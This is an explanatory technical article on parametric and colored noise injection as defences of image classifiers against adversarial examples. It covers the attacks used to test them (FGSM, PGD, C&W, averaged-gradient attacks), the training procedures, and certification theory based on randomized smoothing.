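# Colored and parametric noise injection as defences against adversarial attacks

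## Adversarial attacks and defences that add noise

Noise injection methods protect image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, against deliberate manipulation of their inputs. The network adds random numbers to its input, its weights (the parameters set by training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes), and draws new numbers every time it runs. In early versions, the designer chose the strength of the noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) introduced parametric noise injection (PNI), which makes that strength a trained parameter. Colored noise injection (CNI), from 2020, also trains correlations between the noise on different parameters. How much any of these methods appears to help depends heavily on the attack used to test it.

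### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave it a different label.

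In their explanation, a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Tiny changes to many inputs can therefore add up to a large change in the sum. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, so shifting each by 8/255 can raise the sum by about 96 times m.

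The attack radius, ε, is the largest change that an experiment allows to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most experiments on noise injection allow a change of 8, which is 8/255 (about 0.031) on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. A stronger attack may find examples that a weaker one missed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

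Most of the experiments use two datasets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship and frog. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which makes it harder. Two kinds of residual network also appear repeatedly. In a residual network, blocks of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. ResNet-20 is a small version with 20 layers. WideResNet has many more filters in each layer, and its common 28-10 version has 28 layers and ten times the usual width.

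### How the attacks work

Most attacks start from a gradient. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y, and the gradient of the loss with respect to x gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full length:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

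Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down. FGSM was built for speed, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and it makes no attempt to find the best perturbation. Several small steps do better than one large one, because the attacker can recompute the gradient along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like this:

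xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to within ε of the original. PGD-7 takes seven steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. The attack often starts from a random point inside the allowed range.

The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty that is high as long as the model still gives the right answer. The result is the smallest change the attacker can find that flips the label. A larger c puts more weight on success relative to staying close to the original. Papers report C&W results either as the average distortion that a successful attack needed or as accuracy at a given c. Neither is directly comparable with accuracy under PGD at 8/255, because PGD fixes a radius and raises the loss within it.

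### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples against the current version of the model and training on them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM examples equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

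min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε in any pixel, that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average loss low despite these changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. FGSM was inadequate because, when ε was large, a network trained with it overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

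To support their case for PGD, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much better examples than PGD does. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, which is less certain when a defence adds noise.

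On CIFAR-10 they trained against PGD-7 at a radius of 8/255 and reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, so the longer PGD attack lowered accuracy by about four points even though the model contained no noise. They also found that a network must be larger to be robust than to be accurate on clean images, which matters when comparing results on ResNet-20 with results on WideResNet. The method takes a lot of computation because each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, on top of the ordinary training step.

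### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues make the usual assumption that the attacker also knows the distribution of the noise, but not the particular values the model will draw at test time.

A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, has two main methods, one of which is transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, or takes any other model for the same task, and crafts adversarial examples against it with a white-box method. These examples often fool the target too, though success depends on the substitute. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD-7 examples from an independently trained copy of the same network reduced accuracy to 64.2%, while examples from a copy without adversarial training reduced it only to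 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images.

The other way is to query the target itself many times and estimate its gradient from how the outputs change. In *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) name two such attacks that reappear in later work on noise injection. ZOO estimates the gradient numerically, and NAttack uses natural evolution strategies, which search by random sampling.

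### Why noise might help, and why it raises suspicion

When an attacker runs PGD against an ordinary network, the network stays the same at every step and during classification. Random noise makes it vary between runs. Nemcovsky and colleagues argue that even an attacker with access to gradients only has a randomly perturbed version of the network, and that information from earlier runs does not carry over directly to the current one.

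The same argument is also a reason to doubt these defences, because if the noise merely corrupts the attacker's gradients, the adversarial examples still exist and a more careful attacker will find them. Gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation, is apparent robustness that arises because the attacker's gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues list randomised defences as one of its typical causes, because a gradient from a single draw of the noise is a poor estimate of the gradient averaged over all draws, which is the one the attacker needs.

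Their remedy is the averaged-gradient attack, also called expectation over transformation (EOT). Before each step the attacker runs the model k times on the same image, with fresh noise η₁ … ηₖ each time, and moves along the mean:

g = (1/k) · [ ∇ₓ L(x; η₁) + … + ∇ₓ L(x; ηₖ) ]

This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The price is k times as much computation per step.

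Averaging gradients over a few random draws can greatly weaken a randomised defence. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets activations to zero, and its designers had tested it only with attacks of a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and repaired a numerical instability, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a radius of 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible, but the averaged-gradient attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that held. Athalye and colleagues do not count one defence as more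 robust than another merely because it takes ten times longer to attack.

They also describe five warning signs of gradient masking:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not;
- a larger radius does not raise the attacker's success.

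Later papers took the absence of these signs of gradient masking as proof that a defence did not rely on it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs miss some cases, so a defence can pass the checklist and still owe its robustness to misleading gradients. They consider this problem common among noise-injection defences in particular. Whether it applies to parametric noise injection (PNI) is disputed.

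### AutoAttack

Experimenters can unintentionally overestimate a defence by choosing a poor step size or loss function. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed to remove those choices. Two are variants of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores, which keeps its gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

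Using several attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB did not reduce accuracy, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4% and all the attacks together cut it to 18.5%. The model's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 models without randomness, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 44.0%, compared with the reported 47.0%.

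Croce and Hein adapt AutoAttack for randomised models. They average 20 gradients before each PGD step, so each PGD variant computes 2,000 gradients per image over 100 steps, compared with seven for PGD-7. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. They drop FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. Since a model may classify the same image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next, they report the mean of five runs. In all nine randomised cases they tested, accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than ten points in seven. It fell from 52.8% to 26.3% for one defence that combined randomness with adversarial training, but only from 51.5% to 45.6% in another case.

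### Noise defences before PNI

Adding noise only during training gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this as a control. They randomly changed each pixel by up to ε during training, and their digit classifier still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about as many as with no defence. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its effect along the direction an attacker would choose averages to zero. Later noise defences also added noise at test time.

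*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduces random self-ensemble, which puts a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution in both training and use. To classify an image, the network runs several times with fresh noise and adds up the class probabilities. When noise was added only at test time, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped to around 20%, because the network had never learned to cope with it. Averaging 50 passes instead of using one added about eight percentage points of accuracy under weak attacks, and the first ten passes gave most of the improvement in clean accuracy. Under very strong attacks, the average did worse than a single pass, probably because most of the noisy passes were wrong.

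Liu and colleagues tested their defence with the C&W attack, which they adapted to account for the randomness. At c = 0.01 the defence kept 90.0% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for an undefended network, and at c = 0.2 it kept 34.8%, compared with 2.2%. In their own comparison, PGD adversarial training did slightly better but took about ten times as long. They also give a reason to expect real robustness. For small noise of variance σ², the expected loss is roughly the noise-free loss plus σ²/2 times a measure of its curvature, so training with noise favours a smoother loss. Their argument that low curvature also limits how fast the loss can change assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

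Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, set out to prove something. Differential privacy is a technique from database research: it adds noise to a computation so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the answers. Their defence, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The designer picks an attack size R to protect against, and the noise then has standard deviation

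σ = √(2 ln(1.25/β)) · Δ · R / τ

where τ and β set the strictness of the privacy guarantee and Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input. The network averages its class scores over many noisy passes. If the average score of the top class exceeds e^(2τ) times that of every rival, plus (1 + e^τ)·β, no attack of size R can change the answer. Because the averages are estimates, the actual test uses confidence bounds on them, and a few hundred passes are enough for most images.

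Such a certificate holds against every attack within its size, so gradient masking doesn't undermine it, but the certified sizes are modest. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP could certify 60% accuracy against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, and its clean accuracy fell by about nine points. A change of 8/255 in every value of such an image has a length of about 1.7. Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that the defence would need tighter bounds to be practical against attacks with a per-pixel limit.

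In any network with internal noise, unconstrained training scales up the values before the noise layer until the noise has little effect, which voids the guarantee. PixelDP prevents this by holding the sensitivity of the layers before the noise constant.

In both defences, a person sets the noise level. Liu and colleagues compared four pairs of values on one network and chose a standard deviation of 0.2 for the first noise layer and 0.1 for the rest. Lecuyer and colleagues calculate the noise level from the attack size they have chosen. Rakin and colleagues object that it is not feasible to choose a separate level for each layer by hand, even with a validation set, and they have the network learn the level instead.

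## How parametric and colored noise are defined and trained

In both PNI and CNI, gradient descent learns the noise parameters together with the network's weights during adversarial training. Nemcovsky and colleagues argue for learning the noise strength because the best value depends on both the network and the task.

### Noise with a trained strength

PNI works on one tensor at a time. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as all the weights in a layer, all the activations that a layer passes on, or the input image. Rakin and colleagues define the noisy version of each element vᵢ as

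ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ, with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the tensor's elements. Training adjusts the coefficient α. On every forward pass, the layer computes σ from its current weights, draws a separate ηᵢ for each weight, and adds the scaled noise. It uses the noisy weights for that pass and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

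Because σ is computed from the weights, α sets the size of the noise relative to their spread. If the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025. If training doubled all the weights, the noise would double too. The network therefore can't make the noise relatively smaller by scaling up its weights, which PixelDP had to prevent with a separate constraint. Training can still reduce the noise by lowering α.

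In the PNI preprint, Rakin and colleagues misprint the standard deviation as σ = √((1/N) · Σ(vᵢ − μ)), where μ is the mean of the N elements, omitting the square from (vᵢ − μ)². Differences from a mean always add up to zero, so the printed formula would give no noise. The PNI code, in *noise_layer.py*, calls the ordinary standard-deviation function.

By default, each layer has a single α, which starts at 0.25. Rakin and colleagues chose one α per layer because they were concerned that one per weight would give the network too many parameters and make α harder to train. In ResNet-20, PNI therefore adds 20 trained parameters to the existing total of about 270,000.

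The noise can be added to the weights, the input image, the values entering or leaving each layer, or a combination of these. Noise on the weights did best in their tests and became the default. They say they do not fully understand why, but they suspect it is because weight noise varies every connection separately, whereas activation noise varies only the output of each unit.

### How training adjusts α

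The gradient for α follows from the chain rule, with the random draws treated as constants:

∂L/∂α = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ) · ηᵢ

Each term multiplies the noise on one weight by that weight's effect on the loss. If the noise pushed the weights in a direction that raised the loss, the sum is positive and the next step lowers α. If the noise reduced the loss, the next step raises α.

For small noise, the loss averaged over many draws is roughly the noise-free loss plus α²σ²/2 times its curvature, an approximation used by Liu and colleagues. The average gradient for α is therefore roughly ασ² times the curvature. Near a good solution the loss mostly curves upwards, so noise raises it on average, and gradient descent shrinks α unless something else in the training objective favours increasing it.

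In PNI, adversarial examples have to provide that push. One training step goes as follows:

1. The network classifies a batch of clean images.
2. PGD-7 builds an adversarial version of each image against the noisy network, which draws fresh noise at every step. The attack uses the label that the network predicted instead of the true one, so that the perturbation does not give away the true label.
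3. The noisy network processes both the clean and the adversarial images, and the total loss gives them equal weight: L = ½ · L(clean) + ½ · L(adversarial).
4. Gradient descent with momentum, which also takes earlier gradients into account, updates the weights and every α together.

Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone. Rakin and colleagues added the clean half to balance accuracy on clean and adversarial images, and they consider it key to training α. The network misclassifies both kinds of image if α is too large, and the noise has no useful effect if α is too small. They expected gradient descent to find a value in between.

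Most training also applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Rakin and colleagues exempt α because weight decay tended to drive it to zero. The code allows α to become negative, but its sign makes no difference because the normal distribution is symmetric. By default, adversarial training starts only after the first five epochs, or passes through the training data, according to the notes that accompany the code (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019, *CVPR 2019 PNI*).

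### Why the training attacks must include the noise

Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in three ways, each with noise on the weights and one α per layer. They tested each network with FGSM and PGD-7 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Final α | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.001 to 0.009 | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
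| Adversarial training, noise off while PGD builds the examples | 5.856 in one layer, at most 0.006 in the others | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
| Adversarial training, noise on throughout | 0.049 to 0.771 in the first five layers, at most 0.033 in the others | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |

Under ordinary training, α collapsed in every layer, so a network trained with PNI but without adversarial training ends up almost the same as an ordinary one. Rakin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the optimiser, which removes the noise to fit the training data more closely. The network scores 0% under PGD, but so does a ResNet-20 with neither noise nor adversarial training, so the result does not show that losing the noise caused the failure.

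When PGD attacked a noise-free copy of the network during training, PNI did worse than adversarial training without noise. Plain adversarial training gave 39.14% accuracy under PGD, more than twice as much as this version of PNI. The noise coefficient of 5.856 had not converged, and Rakin and colleagues suspect that the gradients had exploded. Because the noise was nearly six times as large as the spread of the weights, the noisy layer had little in common with its noise-free copy, so the adversarial examples were aimed at a very different network from the one being trained.

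Rakin and colleagues describe the choice of α as part of the min-max game. More noise strengthens the defence but reduces accuracy on clean images. For α to settle at a useful value, the inner maximisation must attack the same noisy network that the outer minimisation trains.

Noise can reduce the adversarial half of the loss either by making the network less sensitive to changes in the image or by masking the gradients that PGD-7 uses to build the training examples. Either effect can lower the training loss by the same amount, so a large final α is not evidence of real robustness.

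The noise was also concentrated in the first five layers, which hold less than 4% of ResNet-20's weights. In the last seven layers, α was at most 0.008, so the noise there was less than a hundredth of the spread of the weights.

### Noise with trained correlations

In PNI, the noise on each weight is independent of the noise on the others. Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) extended PNI with correlated noise in *Smoothed Inference for Adversarially-Trained Models*, an early version of their smoothing paper. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020) then presented the method separately and named it CNI in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*. "Colored" here means correlated across weights or activations and does not refer to a frequency spectrum.

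A covariance matrix Σ describes the noise on N weights. Its diagonal entries are the variances, and the entry in row i and column j measures how far the noise on weights i and j moves together. A full matrix is far too large to train. One of the larger layers in ResNet-20 has 36,864 weights, and the covariance matrix for that layer alone would contain about 680 million distinct numbers. CNI therefore restricts the matrix to the form

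Σ = Λ + VVᵀ

Λ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, and it holds the variance of the independent part of the noise. V has N rows and r columns, where r is the noise rank. To draw a noise vector ε with this covariance, the network uses

ε = Λ^½ · ε_D + V · ε_C

where ε_D and ε_C contain independent draws from the standard normal distribution. ε_D has one entry for each weight. Each column of V is a fixed pattern across the weights, and one entry of ε_C decides how strongly, and with which sign, to add that pattern. All the weights in the pattern then move together. The two parts are independent, so their covariances Λ and VVᵀ add up to Σ.

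Zheltonozhskii and colleagues give both random vectors length N, but the product V · ε_C is defined only if ε_C has r entries, one for each column of V. They used r = 5 in their main experiments, so the layer with 36,864 weights needs five extra random numbers per draw.

Colored noise requires more storage because V adds r parameters for every noisy weight. For ResNet-20 at r = 5, V adds about 1.34 million parameters, and a diagonal entry for each weight adds another 270,000. The network then has about seven times as many trained parameters as before. Rakin and colleagues had criticised Adv-BNN, another defence with random weights, for doubling the size of the model.

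V can be trained in the same way as α. With the noise draws held constant, the gradient for entry (i, j) of V is the gradient for noisy weight i times the j-th entry of ε_C. If a shared pattern tends to raise the loss, training weakens it. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues describe the same balance as in PNI, in which less noise reduces the clean loss and more noise reduces the adversarial loss.

They trained ResNet-20 for 400 epochs against PGD-7, and WideResNet-28-4, a version with four times the usual width, for 100 epochs against PGD-10. The noise in WideResNet-28-4 grew much stronger than in ResNet-20, the opposite problem from a vanishing α. This slowed training badly and hurt the final accuracy. They responded with extra weight decay on V, at 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary weight decay of 0.0001. This sped up training, but the designer now has to tune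 a setting that controls the noise strength, which trained noise was partly meant to avoid.

### A worked example

Take a unit with three weights and a noise rank of 1. Let the independent part have a variance of 0.01 for each weight, so that Λ = 0.01 · I, where I is the identity matrix, and let V be the single column (0.2, 0.2, −0.1). The covariance matrix is then

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
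|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Weight 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Weight 3 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The noise variances for the three weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. The noise on the first two weights has a correlation of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so it usually has the same sign on both. The noise on the third usually has the opposite sign, with a correlation of about −0.63 with each of the others.

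The unit multiplies its input x by the noisy weights and adds up the results. The noise in its output has variance

xᵀΣx = 0.01 · (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + (0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.1x₃)²

For the input (1, 1, 0), the shared noise on the first two weights adds up, and the variance is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. For (1, −1, 0), the shared noise cancels and the variance is only 0.02. Independent noise with the same three variances gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for both inputs, because the signs of the input's entries don't affect the variance when the noise terms are independent.

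The average of 0.18 and 0.02 is also 0.10, so correlation in this example keeps the overall noise the same but shifts it between inputs, giving the first nine times as much variance as the second. Independent noise can't treat (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) differently, even if it is stronger on some weights than on others. In principle, training could use correlation to keep the noise low for the differences that separate one class from another and high elsewhere. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues do not report what patterns the trained V contained, so it is unclear whether this happened in their networks.

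### The link to variational dropout

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues present CNI as a step already taken in an older method. Dropout reduces overfitting by multiplying each layer's inputs by random noise during training. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed that dropout with Gaussian noise amounts to noise on the weights. If the multiplier has mean 1 and variance a, a weight with mean θ has variance aθ². The noise is thus proportional to the size of each weight, whereas in PNI it is proportional to the spread of values across the whole layer.

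Dropout normally uses a fixed a. Variational dropout trains it, for a whole layer, for each unit or for each weight, by maximising

E[log p(y | x, w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is higher when the noisy weights w predict the right labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution q of the noisy weights is from a prior distribution p chosen in advance. With the prior that Kingma and colleagues use, −KL(q ‖ p) contains the term ½ · log a, which falls without limit as a approaches zero. This penalty keeps the noise from vanishing, so variational dropout can train its noise on clean images alone. PNI has no such term and relies on the adversarial half of its loss, so α collapsed under ordinary training.

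Too much noise causes trouble in both methods. Kingma and colleagues capped a at 1 because training got stuck at very large values, where the gradients varied too much. PNI has no cap, and the noise variance in one layer reached 34 times that of the weights when Rakin and colleagues generated the training attacks without noise.

Kingma and colleagues also describe a version with correlated noise, in which all the weights that carry one input share a single random multiplier. In CNI's notation, each input has its own column of V, with entries proportional to that input's weights. CNI fixes the number of columns and learns their entries without this constraint.

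Zheltonozhskii and colleagues cite work by Kingma and colleagues as showing that correlated noise is better than independent noise, but it is weak support for using correlated noise as a defence. The best-performing version used correlated noise, but Kingma and colleagues had also cut its KL penalty to a third, so the result does not isolate the effect of correlation. They also measured errors on ordinary images, not adversarial ones.

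Their analysis also shows a drawback in how PNI trains. The PNI code draws one set of noisy weights for each forward pass and uses it for every image in the batch. This makes the random errors in the images' gradients correlated, so a larger batch does not average them away. In a digit classifier early in training, Kingma and colleagues found that the top layer's gradient had more than six times as much variance with one draw per batch as with their method, which draws noise separately for each image at the output of each unit. Drawing separate weights for each image would also help, but standard convolution software can't apply a different set of filters to each image.

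### One strength per layer or per weight

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues describe PNI as CNI with a rank of zero, but their definition of Λ has a separate entry for every weight, whereas PNI's code defaults to a single α per layer. CNI with a rank of zero therefore corresponds to PNI with one α per weight. Switching from default PNI to CNI involves two changes, since CNI gives each weight its own noise strength and also correlates the noise. As written, the CNI formulas also do not scale the noise by the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

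The first of these changes can account for the whole gain on ResNet-20. He and colleagues report accuracy under PGD-7 of 45.94% with one α per layer, 48.40% with one per output channel and 49.07% with one per weight. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues report 48.84% for CNI on the weights. Clean accuracy fell from 84.89% with one α per layer to 80.69% with one per weight and 78.48% with CNI. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the 0.2-point gap between per-weight PNI and CNI under attack means little, but PNI reached about the same accuracy without any correlations in the noise.

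Zheltonozhskii and colleagues' experiments with different ranks come closer to isolating the effect of the correlations, because only V changes between ranks. But a larger V can also increase the total amount of noise. A cleaner test keeps the total variance fixed, as Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did for noise on activations in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They compared correlated noise, independent noise with unequal variances and independent noise with equal variances, each rescaled to the same average variance per activation. They calculated the correlations from the network's responses to altered images instead of training them, so their experiment tests correlated noise in general but not CNI's way of learning the correlations.

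## What theory says about noise as a defence

Theorems about noise defences apply to two classifiers. One is the noisy network, which draws its noise once, makes one pass and returns the answer, as PNI and CNI do by default. The other is the smoothed classifier, which returns the answer that the noisy network gives most often over all possible draws. If the noisy network classifies an image correctly on 60% of its passes, the smoothed classifier gets that image right every time. Most of the useful guarantees are for the smoothed classifier.

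### A certificate for the majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier then gives its most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. They prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

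R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.24, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.12 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.31. The usual attack on a CIFAR image, at 8/255, has a length of up to 8/255 · √3072, or about 1.74, more than five times the certified radius.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images. Of all classifiers that answer A with probability p_A before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It still answers A with probability

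Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The formula also shows how much averaging contributes. In the example, an attack of length 0.1 can reduce the accuracy of a single noisy pass from 90% to 81% without changing the majority vote. At length 0.31, a single pass may be right only half the time.

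The base classifier can itself be random, so it can be a PNI or CNI network. Because σ measures only the noise on the input, noise on the weights increases the certified radius R only if it raises p_A, and R is zero without input noise.

p_A can't be calculated exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They used 100 passes to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to bound its probability, with a 0.1% chance of error. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. If all M passes agree, the largest radius they can certify is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/M)). For 100,000 passes and σ = 0.24, that is about 0.91. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at the same σ would take more than 30 trillion unanimous passes.

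Classifying an image without certifying it takes far less computation. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, 100 passes took 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues' procedure gives no answer when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of images with 100 passes and 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius.

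On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Networks can be more robust than their certificates guarantee. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for only 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

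### Why per-pixel certificates are small

A Euclidean radius of 0.31 guarantees robustness to a change of only about 1.4/255 (0.31/√3072) in every pixel value. To certify robustness to a change of 8/255 at the same 90–10 split, the Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 1.36, which is larger than the whole pixel range of 0 to 1.

Choosing a different kind of noise does not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a classifier that looks only at the sum of the d pixel values. An attacker who raises each value by ε raises the sum by εd. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, where its standard deviation is only σ√d, so the attacker's advantage grows with √d. For any independent, symmetric noise with the same continuous distribution on each pixel value, they derive the limit

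ε ≤ σ / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B )

With the example's numbers, no such noise can certify more than about 2.5/255, while Gaussian noise achieves 1.4/255. Certifying 8/255 would take a standard deviation of at least 0.78. Uniform noise is much worse, with a limit below 0.07/255 at σ = 0.24. Kumar and colleagues show that when d is large, Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best choice in a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise.

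Their argument for independent noise leaves open whether correlated noise could do better. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, cover every noise distribution, correlated or not. Suppose that smoothing has to protect any base classifier against changes of ε per pixel value whenever the top class leads by more than g. The average noise variance per pixel value must then be at least

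ε² · d · (1 − g) / (800 · g²)

The required variance grows in proportion to d, even if the input noise is correlated. The constant is loose, though. For a CIFAR image, a radius of 8/255 and a lead of 0.8, the formula requires a standard deviation of only 0.034, so it does not rule out a certificate at 8/255 for images this small.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the content of images as they get larger. Cohen and colleagues are less pessimistic, because a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content becomes unrecognisable. An experiment by Blum and colleagues fits this view. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified accuracy at a given per-pixel radius stayed about the same. Enlarging an image adds pixels but no detail, so a network can average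 the extra noise away. The increase in noise with image size is a serious problem mainly when the extra pixels carry information that the network needs.

Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack radius, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. This was the highest certified accuracy in their comparison. A smoothed network might withstand most attacks at 8/255, but a certificate that assumes nothing about the network is unlikely to prove it.

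### Noise confined to a low-rank subspace

Photographs vary mostly along a small number of directions in the space of all possible images, which offers one way round the limits. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) project each 1,024-value colour channel of a CIFAR image onto the 200 directions in which the training images vary most, and add noise only within that subspace. Because the noise is spread over fewer directions, it can be stronger in each by a factor of up to √(1024/200), or about 2.3, without overwhelming the picture.

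The certificate is the one from Cohen and colleagues with a larger σ. It depends on the projection, which removes everything outside the subspace before the image reaches the network. Without the projection, an attacker could perturb the image in directions that have no noise. Low-rank noise alone, such as the shared part of CNI's noise, therefore gives no such guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, at a certified accuracy of 35% for a Euclidean radius of 1.0, the method reached about 65% clean accuracy, compared with about 50% for an earlier method that combined smoothing with adversarial training. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the projection discards some detail.

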